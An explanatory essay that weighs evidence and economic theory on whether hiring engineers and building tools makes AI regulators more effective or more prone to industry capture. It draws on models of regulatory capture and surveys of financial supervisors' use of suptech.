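# Does In-House Technical Capacity Make AI Regulators More Effective or More Captured?

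## What technical capacity and capture mean for a regulator of AI

An AI regulator is a public body that oversees the companies developing artificial intelligence, or that oversees how the firms it already supervises, such as banks or hospitals, use it. Most of the knowledge about how advanced AI systems work is held by the companies that build them, and governments have responded by hiring engineers, writing software and setting up testing units. In-house technical capacity means the technical staff, software tools, computing power and data that a regulator controls itself. Supporters hope that this capacity makes a regulator more effective, meaning that it finds more problems and changes more of what firms do, although a regulator can have many tools without achieving either. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry's influence leads regulation to serve the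 industry instead of the public.

A regulator without experts has to take a company's word for what its system can do and what a proposed rule would cost. But many of the experts it could hire work in the industry or expect to work there one day, and it will probably buy software and computing power from some of the same firms. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel, writing for the Canadian AI institute Mila, calls this tension between needing expertise and risking capture unavoidable, and asks how regulators should arrange their contact with companies to learn a lot and concede little. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues instead that even acquiring the technical knowledge needed to write rules for self-driving cars would risk capture. This is one of his reasons for leaving new technology to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. The disagreement is partly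 about values and partly about how expertise affects a regulator in practice, which can be tested against evidence.

### Using AI, examining AI and acting on the results

People who say a regulator "has AI capacity" may mean any of three abilities, and a regulator can have one without the others. In *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) distinguish two of them: regulating activities that AI has transformed, and using AI to regulate.

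The US Environmental Protection Agency and the University of Chicago built a trial AI system that picks which facilities to inspect for breaches of hazardous-waste law. Detection of violations improved by 47%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a US federal advisory body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has a tool that looks for insider trading by comparing the behaviour of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it. Financial authorities call this kind of software suptech, short for supervisory technology. It can be very useful, but a model that predicts which waste site is breaking the law does not help the agency judge somebody else's model.

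Examining a company's AI takes different skills, as the history of COMPAS illustrates. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and courts in several US states have used it or systems like it. The company's own audits measured overall accuracy, which was about the same for Black and white defendants. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica checked the direction of the mistakes and found that the program tended to rate Black defendants too high and white defendants too low. Both findings can be true. Suppose the program misjudges 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups, so that its accuracy is 70% for both. If 20 of the 30 mistakes in one group are people wrongly rated dangerous, and only 10 of the 30 in the other, people in the first group are wrongly rated dangerous twice as often. Finding that difference requires knowing to look for it and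 having the data to compute it, and in the case of COMPAS a news organisation did so rather than a regulator.

A regulator also needs legal power, and the will to use it, to act on what it finds. In 2004 the SEC let major investment banks calculate their required capital with their own internal models. In exchange it received new powers to oversee the banks, which it left essentially unused, according to *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014). Political leaders can also keep an agency from acting. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current US administration halted oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data for advertising. More engineers at the agency might not have changed that decision.

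### The kinds of capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly acting to steer regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Later writers on AI have adapted this definition. Capture is weak if the public gets less from regulation than it should but more than it would from no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off if the government scrapped the policy or entirely replaced both the policy and the agency. Most of the agencies their contributors examined fell well short of complete capture.

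The requirement of intent would exclude a regulator who had come to see the world as the industry does without anyone having planned it. Such cases are too important to leave out of a question about hiring and training, so the wider sense of capture, which includes industry influence whether planned or not, is more useful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise stresses that capture need not involve corruption, since regulators who know less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them.

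Material capture works through money and careers. Technical capacity can reduce it where a regulator would otherwise depend on outside support. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. One academic told them that some government posts have no public funding and depend on third parties, and that companies can help fill the gap. An agency with its own budget for engineers doesn't need that help. But AI companies would also like to employ engineers who can evaluate advanced models, probably at much higher salaries, so each technical hire could add to the revolving door (the movement of staff between regulators and firms). Whether the prospect of such a job makes regulatory staff more lenient or tougher is disputed, and the research that von Knebel cites points both ways.

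Information capture arises because the regulator depends on the industry for facts and analysis. Companies can withhold information. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed to how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. A regulator that can run its own tests depends less on what companies disclose. In theory, companies can also overwhelm an agency with technical material, though some evidence suggests this is not what generally happens in AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments sent to US federal agencies on 40 possible AI rules and requests for information. It found that, among comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. However, counting citations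 in public comments can't show what companies say in private meetings or choose not to say.

Expertise can also contribute to information capture. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more statistics than anyone else and can produce new ones at will. An agency with many engineers may be better at arguing over technical details, but may also be more willing to accept that these are the right things to argue about. If the agency also builds its tools on a foundation model, a large general AI model that only a few companies supply, it can check the industry's claims only with technology the industry provides.

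Cultural capture is the hardest kind to pin down. Kwak describes three routes: regulators trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. His best example is from 2010, when staff setting up a new US consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An employee of the agency that supervised the bank was also there, and a bank executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

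Hiring more engineers could make such scenes either less or more likely at an AI regulator. Engineers might narrow the gap in status. Wei and colleagues heard that industry figures dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand how AI works because they have never built it, which is hard to say to someone who has. But engineers recruited from AI companies have friends there, and perhaps share the companies' sense of which risks are serious. None of the interviewees thought that regulators already identified with the AI industry as bank supervisors had with banks. That is mildly reassuring, though hardly anyone was enforcing AI rules at the time, so few people could have been captured in this way.

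The former staffer also said that technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be capture, or it could equally be that staff with expertise can tell when a proposal won't work.

### Why the question is hard to test

No index ranks agencies by how captured they are, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (The Regulatory Review). Carpenter similarly complains in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that there is no agreement even on the warning signs.

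Part of the difficulty is that a regulator can count only the violations it detects. That count is the number of violations multiplied by the share detected, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose firms commit 100 violations in a year and the regulator catches 40% of them, which makes 40 cases. It then buys a better tool. Firms notice and commit only 80 violations the next year, of which the regulator catches 75%, or 60 cases. Violations have fallen by a fifth, but published cases have risen by half, which makes compliance seem to have worsened. A drop in cases is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that firms are complying more or that the regulator is looking less.

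Leniency is also hard to interpret. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a rule, so that firms bear billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions. The firms gain, but the public may gain too if the original rule would have cost far more than it was worth. To call the result capture, we need an account of what the public interest required, and Carpenter and Moss insist that it be one that evidence or argument could overturn. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests starting from what the statutes say the agency is for. That is sensible where there is a statute, but it helps less with AI because legislators are still arguing about the aims. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI.

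Even a plain failure can have several causes. Coglianese lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, each of which can favour an industry without any influence from it. An agency with no experts may go easy on firms simply because it doesn't understand them. One of the interviewees said that Facebook enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and that some long-standing rules went unenforced online for up to ten years, because enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to respond. From outside, such ignorance looks much like capture, but it requires a different remedy.

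Carpenter and Moss also warn against treating a good story as proof. Writers on capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. But Olney had an interest in the matter, and his prediction is not evidence that the commission did what he expected.

Finally, agencies don't acquire tools at random. An agency with a capable director and a decent budget will tend both to build good software and to enforce well, so good software and good enforcement would be correlated even if the software had no effect. Researchers often address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

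In a simple example, an agency gives a new screening tool to its northern office but not its southern one. Before the tool arrives, northern inspectors find 10 violations per 100 inspections and southern inspectors find 12. A year later, northern inspectors find 18 and southern inspectors find 15.

| Violations found per 100 inspections | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office (has the tool) | 10 | 18 | +8 |
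| Southern office (no tool) | 12 | 15 | +3 |

Violations rose by 8 in the north, which had the tool. They also rose by 3 in the south, which didn't have it, perhaps because of a new law or a bad year for business. The north would presumably have seen a rise of about 3 without the tool as well, so the tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 8 − 3 = 5.

This calculation cancels out any fixed difference between the offices, so it doesn't matter if one has always been better run. But the result depends on the assumption behind the word "presumably". If headquarters chose the north because an energetic new manager had just arrived there, some of the 5 is due to the manager. The method also can't correct for a poor measure. It estimates the effect on violations found, which, as the earlier example showed, differs from the effect on violations committed.

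### Which bodies count, and why so much of the evidence comes from finance

Many AI regulators are existing regulators whose work now includes AI. GovAI's *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes how Britain directed its existing regulators to govern the uses of AI and avoided regulating the underlying technology directly. A banking supervisor that checks a lender's credit-scoring model is therefore an AI regulator, and so is a health regulator that reviews diagnostic software. Government bodies that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also count, whether or not they can compel companies to act.

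Much of the best data comes from banking and securities. Thousands of banks file standard reports at regular intervals, so researchers can follow the same figures for many firms before and after a supervisor changes its methods. Supervisors and regional offices change at different times, so those that haven't yet changed can serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. Researchers can also trace careers. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The crisis of 2007–2009 also led many scholars to study financial regulation.

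AI offers almost none of the data that the finance studies relied on. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, their products change within months, and when Wei and colleagues did their interviews, no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. A study might have five treated companies and no untreated ones to compare them with, so it could show little. For now, much of the argument has to rely on analogy with finance, and some findings should transfer better than others. People probably treat a firm that might later employ them similarly in both fields. Findings on how much a tool improves the reading of standard bank filings are a less reliable guide, because AI companies have no long run of comparable filings.

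## What economic theory predicts about expert regulators

Economists have built several models of a regulator facing a better-informed firm, and these models differ on whether expertise protects the regulator because they assume different problems. Expertise gives regulators more to conceal when the danger is that they understand what firms are doing but will keep quiet about it, whereas it solves the problem when they would speak up but don't understand.

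The oldest of these theories did not consider expertise. In a 1971 article that ProMarket credits with introducing the theory of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Each firm has more at stake than each customer, so it has more reason to lobby. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms, each customer loses $2 and won't bother to object, while each firm gains $20 million and will hire lobbyists. Later economists allowed for officials who balance several interests and sometimes side against business, but the best-known of their models assumed that everyone had complete information, so an agency would gain nothing by hiring an engineer.

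### Knowledge as something to sell

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in 1991), Laffont and Tirole made capture depend on what the regulator knows. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a monopoly firm whose costs the public pays. The firm's technology may be cheap or expensive, and in either case its managers can cut costs further by working harder. The legislature sees the final bill but can't tell good technology from hard work. A firm with cheap technology can therefore work less hard, submit the same bill as a firm with expensive technology and keep the benefit, which economists call an information rent. The AI equivalent would be a company that could make its model safe cheaply but tells the government that doing so would be ruinous.

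The agency's job is to find out whether a firm's technology is cheap or expensive. It succeeds with probability *p*, which depends on its budget for investigation, and otherwise learns nothing. It can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds by claiming that it found nothing. Only a firm with cheap technology has a reason to pay for that, because disclosure would eliminate its rent.

Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon. They list other ways an industry can reward officials, including the hope of a future job, friendships, help through elected officials, and not criticising the agency in public. All of these are inefficient ways to pay someone. A favour that costs the firm $2 may be worth only $1 to the official, because of the legal risk or because the official would rather have had the money.

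This inefficiency lets the legislature outbid the firm. Suppose the rent is $12 million and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $2. The firm can't make silence worth more than $6 million to the agency, so the legislature can get the agency to disclose low costs by paying it $6 million more when it does. In return, the legislature recovers the $12 million rent. It can also reduce the rent by giving firms that appear to have high costs weaker incentives to cut them, which comes closer to simply reimbursing those firms. A low-cost firm then gains less by posing as a high-cost one, but firms that really do have high costs run less efficiently.

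These defences prevent all bribery in the model. The threat of capture still does damage because the legislature has to offer rewards and weaker contracts to prevent it, and a researcher who only counted corrupt deals would miss that damage.

The expected cost of the rewards is

*p* × *v* × *λ* × *R* / (1 + *k*),

where *v* is the chance that the firm has cheap technology, *λ* is the harm done by raising an extra dollar in tax, *R* is the rent, and *k* is the extra cost to the firm of getting one dollar of benefit to the agency. If *p* is zero, the whole expression is zero. An agency that learns nothing has nothing to sell, so nobody has to pay it to be honest. Someone who worries that technical capacity invites capture could hardly ask for a neater statement of the point.

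In Laffont and Tirole's model, however, the public still gains on balance from a better-informed agency, as long as favours are an inefficient way to pay people. A higher *p* also means that the legislature discovers the truth more often, and each discovery saves a rent larger than the reward it costs. The gain depends on the legislature paying officials for disclosure. If officials earn the same whatever they report, the firm can buy their silence whenever it has something to hide, and much of the investigation budget ends up helping investigators get better jobs. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature wants only the public good, which they admit is an oversimplification.

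Because the agency's power lies in hiding information, any group that benefits when the legislature is uninformed has a reason to capture it, not just companies. In one version of the model, environmentalists want the firm to produce less, and they gain when the agency conceals evidence that would have led the legislature to order more production. Similarly, a campaign against the release of an AI model could benefit if a government tester withheld reassuring results.

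### The regulator who nods

Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model a regulator to whom no one offers anything. The regulator wants to tighten the rules for a bank only if the bank is unsound, and the bank searches for arguments against tighter rules. Each search turns up a random argument, either for or against. In their numerical example, 80% of the arguments a sound bank can find are against tighter rules, compared with 20% for an unsound bank. Because each search costs money, a bank that comes up with an argument against tighter rules is more likely to be sound.

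Arguments also differ in complexity. Some regulators can follow any argument, while others can't assess those above a certain level of difficulty. This doesn't make decisions worse if regulators are willing to admit what they can't follow. A less expert regulator then considers only simpler arguments, and sets the standard so that acceptable ones are as hard to find as those an expert would accept. Its decisions are then as good as an expert's.

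The problem arises when a regulator's future salary depends on seeming clever. An expert would either accept a bank's argument or refute it, so a regulator who admits to not following it reveals a lack of expertise. Less expert regulators therefore accept arguments they don't understand. Banks learn that a bad argument will work if it is complicated enough, and unsound banks are the most eager to try this because they have few good arguments. In the numerical example, half of all banks are sound. Among the banks that an expert regulator leaves alone, 60% are sound however sophisticated the banks become. Among those that a bluffing regulator leaves alone, the share falls from 60% towards 50% as the banks grow more sophisticated. A share of 50% is what the regulator would get by picking banks at random.

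Hakenes and Schnabel have in mind the decision to let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own risk models. Some banks' capital then fell as low as 2% of their assets, unadjusted for risk. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, pay that attracts better experts, and protection for regulators from career pressure.

Expertise clearly helps in this model, but a reputation for expertise that only some of the staff deserve does harm. Officials whom everyone knows to be generalists have no such reputation to lose by asking for a simpler explanation. A new AI agency that hires a few excellent engineers and becomes known for them could put its other staff under pressure to pretend they understand.

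Hakenes and Schnabel deliberately leave out bribes, friendships and jobs at the bank, the channels that make a regulator's knowledge a capture risk in Laffont and Tirole's model. In practice, a bank can both out-argue regulators and offer them jobs. In a footnote, Hakenes and Schnabel quote the Icelandic economist Gylfi Zoega, who described two lawyers from the regulator arriving at a bank to find 19 lawyers ready to demolish any argument they made. He added, "And then, if you do really well, they offer you a job, right?"

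### How much silence would cancel a gain in detection

Technical staff can help an agency detect more problems while also making it more likely to suppress what it finds. A hypothetical example shows how these effects could offset each other, measuring enforcement as the share of all problems that the agency detects and acts on. An agency that detects 30% of problems and suppresses a tenth of those acts on 27% of all problems (30% × 90%). If it hires engineers and then detects 60%, it would have to suppress more than 55% of what it finds for the public to end up worse off (60% × 45% = 27%).

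| Share of problems detected after hiring | Suppression that brings enforcement back to 27% |
|---|---|
| 33% | 18% |
| 45% | 40% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 70% |

The larger the gain in detection, the more capture it can offset. If the new staff raise detection only from 30% to 33%, an increase in the share of detected problems that are suppressed from 10% to a little over 18% would cancel the gain. Detection may also rise by less than the hiring suggests if the agency's tools miss the same problems as the companies' tools.

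The calculation treats all problems as equally serious, which makes a captured agency look better than it is. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm pays for silence in proportion to what it stands to lose. Suppose 10 of every 100 problems are grave. Before hiring, the agency finds 30 problems, 3 of them grave, drops 3 minor ones and acts on the other 27. After hiring, it finds 60, 6 of them grave, and companies persuade it to drop 5 of the grave ones. Its annual report would probably present this as a success, because it now acts on 55 problems, about twice as many as before, and suppresses only 8% of what it finds. But it acts on only one grave problem, down from three.

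### Jobs as a promise to the next official

Laffont and Tirole don't explain why an official would trust a firm to keep its side of an illegal bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a repeated game to explain this. In every round, a firm wants permission to sell a new product that may be unsafe, and the government employs an expert for that round only to look for evidence that it is. The expert can't fabricate evidence but can sometimes hide it, and the firm can offer the expert a job afterwards.

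A firm can reward experts for keeping quiet more credibly with jobs than with secret bribes. Once an expert has kept quiet, the firm has little reason to pay a bribe, because future experts won't know whether it paid. But everyone can see whom the firm hires. If experts who reported no problems go on to good jobs, the next expert will expect the same, and if the firm ever fails to reward one, later experts stop cooperating. The firm therefore keeps rewarding experts without having to promise them anything. De Chiara and Schwarz call this an industry norm and point out that whistleblower protection does little against it, because there is no conversation to report.

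The norm holds only if the firm cares enough about the next round, and it cares more when rounds come often. Economists measure this with a discount factor, the present value of a dollar in the next round. De Chiara and Schwarz's main figure assumes that the product is unsafe half the time, an unsafe product does 30 units of damage, the firm gains 20 from selling, and the expert can hide bad evidence one time in five. Putting those numbers into their formulas gives three outcomes. If a dollar next round is worth less than about 23 cents now, the firm can't credibly promise enough, and experts tell the truth for an ordinary wage. Between 23 and about 86 cents, the government does best by paying a bonus for unfavourable reports. Above that, outbidding the firm costs more than it is worth, and the government does better by tolerating the capture.

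They then add skill to their model. Only able experts can spot danger, and only they would be useful to a company. Skill also gives experts a reason to report faults, because doing so proves their ability, which other employers will pay for. Even so, the bonus needed to keep experts honest rises with the share of able ones. The firm has to reward everyone who reports nothing, including people who couldn't have found anything, and it wastes less money on them when the staff are better. A more skilled agency therefore finds more but costs more to keep honest, much as in Laffont and Tirole's model.

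Banning experts from joining the industry would stop the capture, but it would also lose whatever they would have contributed there. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer to let experts join only if they have reported something unfavourable to the industry, which in their model always beats a complete ban. This result relies heavily on the assumption that nobody can invent a fault, because otherwise an expert who wants an industry job has an incentive to invent one. The assumption may be safe for a leaking pipe, but when an AI model gives a dangerous answer on the four-hundredth attempt, people can disagree about whether there was a fault at all.

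Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking an industry job, do less than one might expect. A delayed salary tempts an official less, but the firm also pays it later and so can afford to promise a larger one. A badly chosen waiting period can leave the government, the firm and the official all worse off.

### Capture without a bargain

In Kwak's account of cultural capture, regulators come to share an industry's assumptions without any bargaining or bluffing. He draws on psychology experiments unrelated to regulation. People sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, participants offered more money to players with the label "star", which was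 supposedly earned in a trivia quiz but actually assigned more or less at random.

A trivia quiz is very different from a bank examination, and these experiments show only that such biases exist, not how much they affect a professional with a rulebook. Kwak accepts that separating cultural influence from honest persuasion will usually be impossible in practice. Researchers can still watch policy being made, as Li (2023) did in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, an ethnographic study of digital trade rules.

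Whether expertise helps depends on which of Kwak's mechanisms is at work. Kwak writes that people defer most to those of high status when it is hard to learn things for themselves, so a regulator who can run the test herself should defer less. But technical training doesn't determine a regulator's group identity. Kwak contrasts a financial regulator who sees herself as the steward of an efficient market with one who sees herself as the defender of ordinary people. They may both want borrowers to be better off, but the first will be readier to believe that letting banks charge high late fees makes credit cheaper overall. An engineer at an AI regulator might likewise see the job as helping a promising technology succeed or as finding out how it fails.

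An agency's purpose may affect who chooses to work there. Before 2010, consumer protection was not the primary task of any of the main US banking regulators, so people who cared most about consumers seldom went to work for them. The Environmental Protection Agency attracts people who already have strong views about the environment, and Kwak notes that writers often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured. This suggests that an AI agency's stated purpose could matter as much as the number of engineers it employs.

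Keeping regulators away from industry altogether could also deprive them of useful information. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* (Tai) presents a formal model in which capture changes the regulator's outlook. It shows that an industry can produce more information when it hopes to win the regulator over, some of which improves the rules.

### Which assumptions fit AI

| | Pay | Careers | Who controls the information |
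|---|---|---|---|
| Laffont and Tirole | The legislature can reward disclosure | A future job is one way to pay for silence | The agency can discover the truth, then hide it |
| Hakenes and Schnabel | Future salary depends on seeming expert | Jobs at the bank are left out | The bank chooses which arguments to show |
| De Chiara and Schwarz | The government can pay a bonus, at a cost to society | The firm publicly hires friendly experts | The expert finds evidence and can sometimes hide it |
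| Kwak | Money is not needed | Past and future colleagues shape loyalties | Regulators trust some sources more than others |

Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can buy knowledge with its own budget. This is partly true of an AI regulator that can test models itself, but the developer still holds the training data, the records of how its own staff use the model, and the models it hasn't released. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* describes a setting closer to AI oversight, in which an agency can learn only by monitoring what the firm does to regulate itself. If access depends on the company's goodwill, the agency's engineers can't investigate much without it, and the company can reward a friendly agency in a new way, by letting it see more. A legal right to inspect would bring AI oversight closer to Laffont and Tirole's assumptions.

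Their remedy fits less well because governments mostly pay staff on fixed scales, and a bonus large enough to compete with an offer from a leading AI company would be hard to defend in public. A rule that the agency must publish every test result, favourable or not, could partly serve the same purpose, since an official can't sell silence about a result that will be published anyway. But the rule wouldn't stop a tester from looking less hard. A tester who barely searched could truthfully report finding no evidence of danger, and outsiders may have no way to tell how thorough the search was.

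AI regulators seem likely to feel pressure to bluff about what they understand. The field is technical and changes fast, and many of the people in it know one another's work, so looking foolish would hurt a regulator's reputation. The simpler rules that Hakenes and Schnabel recommend are also harder to write for AI than for banking. A bank supervisor can fall back on a plain ratio of capital to assets. The closest equivalent for AI is probably a limit based on the computing power used to train a model. That limit is easy to state, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

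De Chiara and Schwarz's conditions fit AI regulation uncomfortably well. A few companies release new AI models every few months, so they deal with the same agencies repeatedly, and the public usually knows when a government tester joins one of them. But their economic model has only one regulated firm. With several firms, an engineer who exposes a flaw in one company's AI model may impress its rivals, who have no reason to punish the discovery unless they expect the same person to test them next. Only studies of real careers can show whether employers reward friendly regulators or able ones.

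## Surveys and interviews on the capacity regulators have

Most of what researchers know about regulators' technical capacity comes from asking the regulators. One annual series of surveys covers central banks, bank supervisors, and insurance and securities regulators. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university group that studies suptech and helps authorities adopt it, produces the series with a company called Digital Transformation Solutions. In 2022, 54 financial authorities reported using suptech. The number was 171 in 2024, according to the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter*, and 197 in 2025, according to Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*.

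This apparent rise of more than threefold in three years comes from surveys that don't follow a fixed group of authorities. The *State of Suptech Report 2022* drew on 146 authorities, according to the Digital Frontiers Institute's page on the report. *State of Suptech Report 2023*, by Di Castri, Grasser and Ongwae, had answers from only 64. The number of respondents rose to 139 in 2024, still fewer than the 171 authorities that supposedly had suptech that year.

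The Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) is an early summary, written when 127 authorities had answered. Of those in advanced economies, 75% had at least one tool in operation, compared with 58% in emerging and developing economies. That is between 74 and 95 authorities, depending on the mix of countries, but the summary's headline figure was 164. The others presumably come from earlier surveys and the Lab's online catalogue of tools, so the total might still include an authority that tried a tool in 2022 and later gave it up.

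Another oddity is that the 2025 count has 26 more authorities than the 2024 count but 33 more countries, which can't happen if the Lab only added new authorities to the old list. Either some authorities dropped out or the counting method changed. The Lab also narrowed its definition of suptech in 2024 to the most advanced tools, which should have lowered the totals. So suptech has almost certainly spread, but these totals don't give a reliable growth rate.

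The same goes for the gap between rich and poor countries. It was 19 percentage points in 2022, 25 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The Lab described this as a steady narrowing, although the gap widened in 2023. For 2025, Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports 85% in advanced economies and 53% in developing ones, a gap of 32 points. A change in who answered the surveys is a more likely explanation for this increase than authorities in developing countries having stopped using their software.

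### How deeply regulators use AI

An authority with one tool in operation may hardly use it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 regulators and 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents placed their organisations on a five-step scale that ran from little or no AI use, through exploring and piloting, to "scaling" and "transforming". Only 20% of regulators chose one of the top two steps, compared with 40% of firms. Two of the 130 regulators said that AI was transforming their work. In advanced economies, 33% of regulators chose one of the top two steps, compared with 10% elsewhere.

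Regulators reported even less use of AI for particular tasks. The most common use was monitoring markets for misconduct. Of the 74 regulators with this task, 23 were using AI for it in some form, and only seven had fully deployed a tool. *Starting with the basics* (2025), a review of generative AI in supervision by staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, reports that most of the applications in use did basic document processing.

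Other surveys of AI use among supervisors give very different figures, which can all be right because each survey counted something different. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* reports that the share of supervisors using AI rose from about 24% to about 74% in a year, based on 35 institutions in the later survey. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the ratings company S&P Global, report from the 2025 State of SupTech survey that only 2% had generative AI in sustained use. *Making suptech work*, a BIS study by Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), gives a figure between these for AI tools of any kind.

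| What counted as using AI | Share of authorities | Authorities answering | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in sustained deployment (2025) | 2% | 148 | Fernández and colleagues |
| An AI tool fully deployed (2024) | 7% | 76 | Gambacorta and colleagues |
| AI "scaling" or "transforming" (2025–26) | 20% | 130 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Any AI use at present (2026) | 74% | 35 | Central Banking |
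| At least exploring AI (2025–26) | 92% | 130 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |

This table can be quoted selectively to show either that regulators have caught up (the bottom rows) or that they are helpless (the top rows). The 20% figure is probably the most useful, since it excludes both pilots and people trying a chatbot, but it is still based on each regulator's opinion of itself.

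### What regulators know about the AI that firms use

These figures all concern regulators' own use of AI, and the figures on what they know about the industry's use are worse. Of about 120 regulators that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's question, 24% collected data on how far the firms they supervise had adopted AI, and 43% did not collect it and had no plans to start within two years. Only 18% collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

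Bias is the most striking case. Half of the regulators ranked it among the top five risks of AI in finance, but only 5% collected any data on it, and 59% had no plans to. Firms are unlikely to supply this data, since 65% of those that answered said they did not monitor their AI models for bias. In most countries, the regulator has no data to check, whereas journalists in the COMPAS case could obtain the scores and check them.

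These figures are more reliable than the ones about maturity, because whether an authority collects a certain kind of data is a factual question that the official filling in the form can usually answer. But participation was voluntary, and regulators interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, so the true shares may be lower.

Regulators also rate their own skills as weak. Fernández and colleagues report that 54% of 148 supervisors in the 2025 State of SupTech survey said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models, and 56% said they had limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation in general. Officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to report weak skills, but most people dislike admitting that they can't do part of their job. If the answers are honest, more than half of these supervisors could face the temptation to bluff that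 Hakenes and Schnabel describe, though the survey doesn't show how many would admit their limits to a bank.

The regulators in these surveys oversee banks and insurers that use AI, and few if any oversee the companies that develop it. Examining a lender's credit model is hard, but the supervisor usually has long experience of lending and a legal right to the lender's records. A regulator of AI developers would need the same technical skills and more, without comparable experience to draw on. So a new AI regulator would, if anything, start out with less capacity than the 54% suggests.

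When the Cambridge researchers asked about priorities for AI oversight, 79% of regulators chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments, and the same share chose clearer guidance. Among firms, 44% chose such investment and 69% chose clearer guidance. These answers are weak evidence that industry does not especially want better-equipped regulators, which would count against the idea that technical capacity serves industry. The evidence is weak because firms benefit directly from clear guidance but only indirectly from investment in regulators.

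### Which authorities build more tools

Gambacorta and colleagues studied what authorities with many suptech tools have in common, using 112 authorities' answers to the 2024 State of SupTech survey. The survey listed 104 possible uses of suptech, in areas such as money laundering and climate risk. For each use, authorities reported whether they had a proof of concept (a trial of whether the idea is feasible), a working prototype or a deployed tool.

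The average authority had about seven deployed tools, but many had none and one had 45. An ordinary regression copes badly with numbers like these, because the reasons an authority starts at all may differ from the reasons it goes on to build a lot. Gambacorta and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which separates the two. It first estimates the chance that an authority has any tools. Then, looking only at authorities that have cleared this hurdle, it estimates how many they have. If *π* is the chance of having none, the chance of having exactly *y* tools, where *y* is at least one, is

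(1 − *π*) × *f*(*y*) / (1 − *f*(0)),

where *f* is the negative binomial distribution, which statisticians use for counts that are very spread out. Dividing by 1 − *f*(0) takes the zeros out of *f*, since the first step has already dealt with them.

Suppose that authorities of some type have a 60% chance of having any tools, and that those with any have ten on average. The expected number is then six. Two quite different policies could raise it to eight. Getting hesitant authorities to start could raise the chance of having any tools to 80%, or helping keen ones do more could raise the average among those with tools to a little over 13.

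Standalone bank supervisors were about 23 percentage points more likely than central banks to have deployed at least one tool. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that supervision inside a central bank has to compete with other functions for money and staff. Larger authorities were more likely to have built a prototype, but no more likely to have deployed a tool.

The clearest result among authorities that had started was that those with a dedicated suptech unit had 6.5 more deployed tools than those without, almost as many as the average authority has in total. Gambacorta and colleagues lean towards the explanation that setting up a unit leads to more tools. But an authority that already has a dozen tools may set up a unit to manage them, and a single year's survey can't separate these explanations.

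The detailed results on strategies are harder to believe. The survey covered formal plans for suptech, data governance and digital transformation. Having any one of these plans alone was associated with eight or nine fewer deployed tools. Having all three was associated with about 20 more tools according to the study's abstract, but 24 more according to its discussion of the results. The study interprets this to mean that planning works only when it is joined up.

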